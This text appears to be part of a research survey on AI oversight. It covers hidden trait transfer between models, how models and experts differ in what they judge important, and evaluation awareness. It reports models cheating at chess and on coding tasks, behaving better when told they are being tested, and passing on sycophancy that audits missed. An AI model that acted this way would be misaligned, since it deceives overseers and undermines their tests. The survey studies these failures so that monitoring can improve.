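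Lists of numbers are unusual training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used ordinary sentences instead. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students that trained on the rest preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. (With numbers, the owl had gained 48 points.)

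In a harsher test, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins did not cause the rise. A person checking this data for bias would expect it to turn a model against dolphins. No human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, but a third model found that well under 1% of them softened or reversed the insult.

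The student may also acquire something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 related answers. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The figure would have been about 97% if all 30 answers had been equally likely to gain most, so the results still show some transfer of the exact trait. Because other answers often gain more, a test for only the suspected trait can underestimate the change.

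Amjith and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning also affects generated images. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which interprets prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, then put it back into the generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures with a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and art styles hardly changed, because in this generator they depend on a shift in how one particular word is interpreted, while the student's shift is spread over the whole prompt.

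Students often picked up the teacher's subject without its attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a colour they loved in 3% of answers when the teacher hated it and 65% when the teacher loved it.

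Models can also pick up more complex behaviour this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed everything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while a control student scored 26.6%. The best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%, so a single vector may not account for every case. The same data did not improve letter counting in Nemotron, a model from another family.

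In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote number lists, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a planted trigger this way. But the chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. All these tasks are also artificial, and nobody knows how much of this happens in commercial training.

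### Recovering the trait with a program

The number lists do contain the trait, and a program with access to the right model can get it out. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt $s$ that makes the teacher's replies $y$ to the requests $x$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big]$$

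With unlimited unfiltered data, no prompt can predict the teacher's lists better than the teacher's own. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so the SALVE method starts with 128 embeddings that don't have to correspond to real tokens and adjusts them to make the lists more probable. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in words. The model produces several versions of each sentence, and SALVE keeps the versions that best predict the lists.

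SALVE recovered 20 prompts from lists generated by teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. One prompt from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other kinds of automated prompt search never found the animal, even when their prompts made the lists more probable. SALVE sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not changed a student, so a positive result is a warning about the data but doesn't prove that a student would acquire the trait.

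If the data is no longer available, the student's weights may be enough. The weight lens of Amjith and colleagues works on the adapter's additions $\Delta W_m$ to the matrices that write into the internal state. For each candidate word $w$, they calculate a direction $\hat{\boldsymbol{\tau}}_w$ from the original model by taking its internal state after phrases such as "This is a cat" and subtracting the average for other words. The score is

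$$s(w)=\sum_m\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol{\tau}}_w^{\top}\Delta W_m\rVert^2$$

A word scores high if the additions push the internal state strongly along that word's direction, and zero if they only push at right angles to it. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When it missed, it ranked a close word first, such as "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The lens also identified colours that never appeared in the generated pictures.

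The lens did better than asking the student. With 30 possible answers, it put the trait first for 25 students, while ranking the student's own answers by probability did so for at most 17. The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student without a trait, so a reviewer needs neutral students for comparison. With ten of those, the scores separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly. The tests mostly used one model, with teachers that got their trait from a prompt, and every trait could be named in a word or two.

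A disposition is harder to find when it isn't tied to a single word. Madl trained student models on the probabilities of a teacher model that agreed with users' false claims, excluding those for words that express agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families.

### What data review can and cannot catch

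Reading the data can still reveal a trait that leaves some trace in the meaning of the text. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a favourite country, religion or politician answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Students still pick up the preference, even when they come from other model families. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, which would explain why other models can learn it. So the traces that a reader can find tend to be the ones that can pass a trait to any model.

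Reviewers are unlikely to find the bad documents among number lists or faithful paraphrases, however many they read, because they have almost no chance of recognising one. They also can't clear a dataset for every student model, because the same number lists may leave one student unchanged and strongly affect another with a smaller adapter.

Knowing which model generated the data is more useful. The Nature version of the original study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), recommends examining where models and training data come from, as well as how the models behave. If the teacher and student share a base model, developers should test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its outputs, even if the outputs look harmless.

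Changing how the student is trained may also help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping the student's predictions close to the original model's early in training reduced transfer more consistently than paraphrasing the data did. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that constraints on training make transfer stronger, but the two studies used different kinds of constraints, and nobody has compared them in the same experiment.

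Developers can measure how a dataset changes a student by training a second student on data from a neutral copy of the teacher and comparing the two students. They need this comparison because, in the mitigation study, even data from a teacher without a preference could shift a student's answers. They should test the students with the system prompt used in training and with other system prompts, and ask about related traits. They should also test at several points during training, since a trait can appear partway through and be gone by the end.

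## What matters in a document or a picture: people and models compared

The content of ordinary documents and photographs is in plain view, unlike the owl in the previous section's number lists, but people and models may still disagree about which parts are important. Researchers can compare the two by asking both for ratings, checking what each includes in a summary, or removing something and seeing whether the description changes. The results matter for oversight because a reviewer who reads a model's summary of a long record sees only what the model selected.

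### What a summary leaves out

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the summary study discussed in the first section, assumes that a writer who runs short of space drops the least important content first. The researchers asked 13 models, the newest from 2024, for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The texts were clinical trial abstracts, sections of papers on language technology and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts.

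For each kind of text, the researchers drew up 10 to 21 questions that such texts usually answer, for example "What was the main intervention used in the study?" A model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into single claims. A program then checked which claims the summary supported. A question's score is the share of its claims that the summary supports, so three supported claims out of four give a score of 0.75.

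For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually gave the study's focus and the condition being treated. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Summaries could also keep content that was rare across the abstracts. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently.

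The researchers then had 18 experts rate how important each question was for a summary, from 1 to 5, and gave the models the same task. These are some of the results, with the summary scores converted to the same scale:

| Question | Model summaries | Models' ratings | Experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant statistical results (trials) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Main intervention (trials) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
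| Implications and recommendations (trials) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Broader context of the study (astrophysics) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Limitations of the study (astrophysics) | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating, because without them a reader can't tell whether the treatment worked. When prompted for its reasons, a model also described these results as essential. Yet the summaries covered the results much less fully than the implications, which one physician wanted to leave to the reader.

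Each model ranked the questions almost identically across five runs, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the scores are averages over a whole collection, which evens out most of the variation, and even "summaries" made of randomly chosen sentences reached 0.92. When the researchers compared runs claim by claim, agreement was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

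The average correlation between the summaries and the experts' ratings was only 0.24. But the experts also disagreed with each other, and the picture changes from one kind of text to the next:

| Texts | Experts with each other | Summaries by individually reported models, with experts | Random sentences, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
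| Language technology | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

For meetings, these models matched an expert almost as well as another expert did. For the two kinds of scientific paper, the experts agreed so little that the models had almost no shared human view to match. Clinical trials were the only case where the experts agreed moderately well and the models clearly fell short, doing no better than random sentences. But only three physicians took part. They rated questions in general and didn't write summaries, so people's own summaries might also differ from their ratings.

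The models could not report their own priorities well. Their ratings varied a good deal between runs, with an average correlation of 0.45, and correlated at only 0.33 with what their summaries contained. The ratings could be closer than the summaries to the experts' views, as with GPT-4o, whose ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53 and whose summaries did at 0.25. So a reviewer who asks a model what it considers important may get a sensible answer that poorly predicts what its summary will include.

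### Highlights and novels

Newer models do better on at least one test. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web documents in which at least 12 people had highlighted passages for their own use. Both researchers work for Glasp, the company that runs the highlighting service. Readers tend to highlight long sentences near the beginning, so a program that kept only the opening of each document would appear to match their choices. To avoid this, the study compared each often-highlighted sentence with less-highlighted ones of similar length and position in the same document.

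They asked models to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the matched ones. For comparison, they ran the same test on individual readers, leaving each reader's own marks out of the count. In the 92 documents where this was possible, the gap between popular and matched sentences was 18.2 percentage points for a single reader, 18.4 for GPT-5.4 and 23.0 for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error overlap, so Claude's lead over a human reader is uncertain. A word-counting method from 1958 had a gap of 8.8 points on the full set, so a fair part of what readers choose can be predicted without understanding the text.

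Nakayashiki and Watanabe leave open why their result is so much better than the earlier one. Their study used newer models, had readers mark passages they wanted to keep instead of rating questions, and had models rank sentences instead of writing summaries. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as the gap was 15.8 points when it asked which sentences were important to keep but 7.4 when it asked which ones a typical reader would highlight. Together with GPT-4o's ratings, these results suggest that models can recognise important content better than their summaries show, though neither study tested both recognition and summarising in a current model.

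People and models also summarize very long texts differently. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, using a model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. Human summaries covered the books fairly evenly, while most models gave extra space to the ending. This emphasis on the ending was stronger when the models received the full text than when they got only the title and had to rely on memory, and it grew with model size.

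The shift toward later chapters is modest on average. If 0 is the start of a book and 1 the end, the average position of the chapters described was 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest models also skipped about as many chapters as people did. People skipped 22%, GPT-5.4 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, but the small Qwen3.5-9B skipped 45%. The matching was imperfect, so small differences between models mean little.

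A summary that selects different content can still be useful. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists scored summaries by experts and by Anthropic's Sonnet, and the scores did not differ significantly. Experts averaged 9.14 for correctness and 8.86 for completeness, against 9.12 and 8.40 for Sonnet. The expert summaries were still preferred most often, and their advantage in usefulness (8.14 against 7.34) narrowly missed significance. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) covers several subjects and is less favourable to the models. Human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source when the assessment excluded fluency. This matters for reviewers because they normally see only the fluent text.

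### Removing objects from photographs

Eye tracking records where people look, which depends on much besides importance. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a contest to predict readers' eye movements in which a system using only length and position had an average error of 4.219, compared with 3.813 for the winning system, which used many more features. In pictures, people tend to look at the centre and at faces, whatever the task. A model has no gaze to compare, and its attention weights are a doubtful substitute, for reasons given in the first section.

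Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, therefore used a measure that works for both people and models. They took 307 photographs from a collection made for eye-tracking research, used an image generator to remove one object at a time, and checked whether descriptions of the scene changed. They call this measure Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, and it applies the counterfactual effect to pictures. They collected 16,289 usable descriptions of the originals and the 1,306 edited pictures from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene, and had 19 models describe the same pictures.

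A separate program turns each description into a list of numbers $\mathcal{E}(d)$ that represents its meaning. If $d_1,\dots,d_N$ describe the original picture and $d'_1,\dots,d'_N$ describe the version without object $o$, the object's score is

$$\text{CSS}(o)=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(\mathcal{E}(d_j),\mathcal{E}(d'_k)\big)$$

For example, if the average similarity is 0.9 after removing a lamp and 0.6 after removing a dog, the lamp scores 0.1 and the dog 0.4. Two descriptions of the same picture differ somewhat, so even an irrelevant object scores above zero. The objects' ranking is therefore more informative than their scores.

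Wen and colleagues determined the most important object in each picture from about five people's descriptions. Based on their own descriptions, the remaining people agreed on that object in 73% of pictures. The models did so in 57% to 65%, which is 8 to 16 percentage points below the human rate but above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

The models' descriptions depended more than people's on how large, central or high in contrast an object was, and less on whether it was a person. Size seems to matter most to this difference, since the models with the strongest preference for large objects tended to agree least with people (a correlation of −0.61 across models).

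In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions more than removing any other object, but this was not true for any of the 19 models. A white bird took up far more of the picture. Without the rod, some people mistook the remaining fishing equipment for rubbish. The models often inferred from the other objects that someone had been fishing, or described the rod as if it were still there. These responses are very different, but both leave the description almost unchanged, so the rod gets a low score. A low score can therefore mean either that a model overlooked an object or that it had enough other evidence to describe the scene without it. A reviewer can check whether a model saw the rod by asking about it directly, with and without the rod in the picture.

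### Odd items and invisible patterns

People spot a red apple among green ones without searching. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduces SalBench, a benchmark built from pictures of this kind. It has 2,514 artificial grids, where one item differs in colour, orientation or size, and 2,001 photographs, where the odd object can differ in several ways at once. The model has to name every feature that sets the odd item apart. The F1 score combines the share of correct features it names with the share of its answers that are correct.

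GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids but 47.6 on the photographs, and Claude Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2. The results don't quite support the suggestion in the paper's title that the models don't see the odd object. When the researchers told GPT-4o where the object was in a photograph, its score was almost unchanged at 47.3, and when they put a red box around the object, it fell to 42.6. This help should have raised the score if the trouble had been finding the object. Choosing between seven labels such as "pattern", "shape" and "location" is also harder than noticing that something is odd, and people might disagree about the labels too.

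The grids allow a cleaner test, because only one feature differs. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy by the size of the difference:

| Odd feature | Large difference | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Colour | 99.8% | 100% | 66.1% |
| Size | 93.3% | 59.1% | 36.8% |

The medium size differences are the most informative. Items there have up to three times the area of their neighbours, or as little as a third, but GPT-4o missed the difference in about two grids out of five. In the last column, some items are nearly the same size as the rest, so people would struggle too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

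Models can also use patterns in pictures that people cannot see. Wen and colleagues cite the best-known argument for this, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). Researchers already knew that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mistake a picture of a dog for a cat, and many thought of this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to a whole training set and labelled each picture with the wrong class that the classifier now gave it. To a person, these looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, including dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it correctly recognised many cats in unaltered pictures.

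The new classifier could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them. A classifier that relies on such patterns is using real evidence that people can't see. As in subliminal learning, the useful signal is in a part of the data that looks meaningless, but here it concerns the class of the picture and doesn't depend on a shared starting model. Inspecting a picture more closely would not help a reviewer, but running the model on slightly altered copies can reveal that its answer depends on details nobody can see.

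### A car wash 50 metres away

In documents, a prominent detail can distract a model from an unstated condition. When asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, several models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with a similar trap. Each asks for a plan or a calculation that makes no sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car with petrol, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Prices, distances and times, six numbers per question on average, invite the model to start calculating. A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and doesn't carry on with the task:

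| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed the problem but carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

These rates are far higher than we should expect in everyday use, partly because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the questions until strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed. The scoring is also strict, since a reply that warns the user and then does the calculation anyway counts as a failure. The researchers tested no people, so the study doesn't show how many would fail the same questions.

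The second column of figures is more interesting for oversight because GLM-5.1 often recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after noticing, but that figure leaves out the cases where it noticed and declined. Models that failed in this way usually knew the underlying fact but didn't apply it. When Wu and colleagues took such failures from four models and asked about the fact without the numbers and the plan, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of cases.

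Questions with more numbers had lower success rates, which fits the idea that the numbers distract the model, but these questions may be harder for other reasons. Removing the numbers from a question and asking it again would be a better test.

A simple opening instruction to check first whether the task is feasible raised the success rate of both models Wu and colleagues tried it on. It worked better than forcing the model to write a verdict on feasibility before continuing, perhaps because the verdict became a formality. In a much smaller test, Jo (2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It was right 30% of the time with details about the car and where it was parked, and 85% of the time with a reasoning format that made it state the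 goal of the trip first.

### Model summaries and graders as tools for oversight

Suppose an AI agent leaves a log of several thousand lines, and a reviewer relies on a model's summary of it. However carefully the reviewer reads the summary, they won't see what it leaves out. None of the studies above used agent logs, but they suggest that the summary may omit technical details to which models give less weight than experts do, and events far from the end of the log.

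A reviewer can reduce the problem by telling the model what to report. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* recommends this for summaries in general. For a log, the list might include deleted files, payments, failed commands and requests for more access. If the log records these events in a fixed format, an ordinary program can extract them all, and the model only has to explain them. Asking the model afterwards whether it left out anything important is a weaker check, because the models' stated priorities matched their summaries poorly.

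Another program can check the finished summary for omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for summaries of hospital records. The program judges whether each sentence in the record belongs in a summary, which it learns from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. It separately judges whether the new summary covers that sentence. A sentence that belongs but isn't covered counts as an omission. Keeping the judgments separate is useful because the standard of importance comes from people, not from the model that wrote the summary. To work on agent logs, the method would need past reports by human reviewers, and it might miss kinds of misbehaviour that those reports never mentioned.

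Developers can also measure the gaps directly by inserting a known event, such as an unauthorised password change, into copies of a log and counting how often the summary mentions it. They should place the event at the beginning, middle and end of the log, and vary how dramatic it looks. This works like the canaries used to measure memorisation, and gives a figure for the summariser and kind of log in use.

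Many developers also use models to grade other models' answers. A grader has to decide what matters in an answer, so it can have the same blind spots as a summariser. The unstable ratings of the 2024 models are one reason to be cautious about graders. Another is that, in the searches for adversarial text, barely half of the attacks that a model judge counted as successful against one model had worked.

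Using several models doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In Wu and colleagues' test, all 12 models failed 207 of the 1,145 questions. If each model had failed at the same rate but independently of the others, all 12 would have failed only about 16. The questions were selected for difficulty, which makes shared failures more likely, and checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Still, 12 models from different companies could all accept the same impossible plan, so their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

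It helps to leave less of the judgment about importance to the grader. Wu and colleagues gave their grading model an explanation of the trap with each answer, so it didn't have to find the problem itself. Without such an explanation, a developer can have the grader state the purpose of the task and then ask about each condition separately, such as whether the car will be at the car wash. People should also mark a sample of the answers before they see the grader's marks, because a fluent justification can draw their attention to the same details that misled the model.

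## Signs of a test: what tells a model it is being evaluated

The models that answered the car-wash questions wrongly had overlooked something. A test can fail because the model notices that it is being tested, which the designer hoped to hide. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell an evaluation from deployment, which is ordinary use by people or programs.

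A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately do poor work in a test of its abilities. In each case, the test doesn't measure what the model would do in ordinary use.

### Asking the model

The first systematic measurement was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real conversation does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83, and the top score on transcripts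 of agents alone was 0.95. People were better than the models overall, at about 0.92 according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

On chat transcripts alone, humans scored 0.819. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 37 open models on those transcripts, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Instruction tuning mattered more than size, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.07.

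Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts. They put up to five questions to the model about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from real use, and averaged the answers:

$$P(\text{eval})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the model answers "evaluation" to question $k$ and 0 otherwise, so four such answers out of five give 0.8. The 12 models had AUROC scores between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored highest in its family. The transcripts differ from the earlier ones, so 0.89 can't be compared directly with the human score of 0.92. We don't know whether today's models have overtaken people, though it would not be surprising if they had.

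Whether a model classes a transcript as a test depends a good deal on what it is asked. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two work-like benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the transcripts came from. The judgment also depends on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge each other's real conversations, and every judge found those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. The average $P(\text{eval})$ was 0.41 for Claude's conversations and 0.60 for Gemini's, a difference due mostly to writing style.

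Asking a model whether it is being tested brings up the idea of a test. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That bound doesn't hold if the model answers dishonestly to hide its ability to recognise tests.

### Reading the text and probing the internal state

One can avoid prompting the idea by searching the model's answers and reasoning text for mentions of a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests where models without reasoning text mentioned being evaluated less than 1% of the time, although they did not obviously behave as if unaware. Outsiders also can't always read the reasoning text. (How far people can rely on it when they can is the subject of the next section.)

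Probes don't depend on what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the internal states $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{user}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{evaluator}}\big),\qquad s(x)=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

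A low score $s(x)$ means that prompt $x$ puts the model in a state like the one produced by "evaluator". In all six open models tested, the score separated users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. A more test-like score was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, a random direction did at least as well.

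One reading is that the models recognise tests and don't write about it. Another is that the probe detects something else that benchmarks have in common. Devbunova tested this second possibility on Llama-3.1-8B by varying format and purpose separately. She trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and users' messages, then gave it users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. She also trained a second probe on examples of all four kinds. The table shows how often each classed a prompt as a test:

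| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational line from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User's message | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User's message in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe looks much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The conversational lines are the openings of dialogues, and a person would see little in them to suggest a test. Heidari and colleagues avoided training on format, but they compared users' chats with benchmark questions, so format may explain part of their result too.

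### Which cues give a test away

Format can also mislead models that answer questions about transcripts. Nayan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, and that the best open model reached only 0.622 on them. Memory is another cue, since models sometimes name a benchmark they saw in training, which is one of the categories of reasons that Needham and colleagues drew up. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context.

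In simulated office work, the task itself can reveal that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models act as research assistants in an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the models were asked to identify the tests, they often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation. The researchers themselves had noticed other flaws in simulations made with Petri, the open-source program they started from. Petri sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results, or played a user who didn't behave like a real one.

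People and models therefore share some cues, but nobody in these studies asked both to mark the giveaways in the same transcripts. The human score of 0.92 measures how well people sort transcripts, not which cues they use. Some results hint that people and models notice different things. The style of the AI's own replies influenced every model that judged them, but a designer focused on making the user and the tools believable may overlook it. When Devbunova rewrote users' messages in a dry academic tone without changing their structure, the standard probe classed almost none of them as tests, though a human reader might take that tone as a sign of one.

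Models also differ in how much they rely on wording about evaluation. On a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often disregarded such wording and focused on the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated it as decisive. One model may therefore treat a scenario as real when another does not.

### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. In the institute's earlier sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%, both with reasoning text. The tests may not be comparable in detail, but a difference this large is hard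 to attribute to method alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the new figures, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%, and it measures something narrower. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema rightly objects that the company doesn't report in which direction those choices changed, or by how much.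 Transcripts in which the model became more careful and transcripts in which it became more reckless would both count towards the 43%.

Both percentages come from tests, where the suspicion is correct. They don't show how well the model recognises a test unless we also know the rate in real use. If the model also considered the possibility of a test in 90% of ordinary coding sessions, the 96% would mostly reflect a general wariness. Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

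### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model's mentions of a possible test may be harmless. Souly and colleagues counted every such mention, however hypothetical, and found that models often went on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if it were real. Under Anthropic's published guidance, as cheema quotes it, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that followed this guidance perfectly could mention tests however often it liked without making any result less valid.

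Training also affects how often models mention tests. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In Olmo3-32B, an open model with published intermediate versions, Heidari and colleagues found at least a weak sign of awareness in 0.9% of answers before fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. This fits the idea that voicing suspicion is a habit. But the probe also separated tests from users' messages better after the first round of fine-tuning, so the model may have become both better at recognising tests and more likely to mention them.

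Counting mentions can't settle the matter. One has to change a cue and see whether the behaviour changes, as with any other counterfactual effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with a programming task built to tempt an agent into cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The only change to the prompt was an opening line that called the environment part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

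| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's good behaviour depended heavily on being told about the test. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. They still cast doubt on Fable 5.2's near-zero cheating rate on almost all of the benchmark's other environments. The model may have become more honest, or it may have recognised the traps. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had an exploitable flaw.

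Older and smaller models tend to comply with fewer harmful requests when told they are being evaluated, but also when told the situation is real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and varied the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These opposite cues may have similar effects because both make the request sound more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

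Refusal rates can also change without a matching change in compliance. In 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), and ambiguous answers made up the rest of the difference. A designer who counted only refusals would have overestimated the danger.

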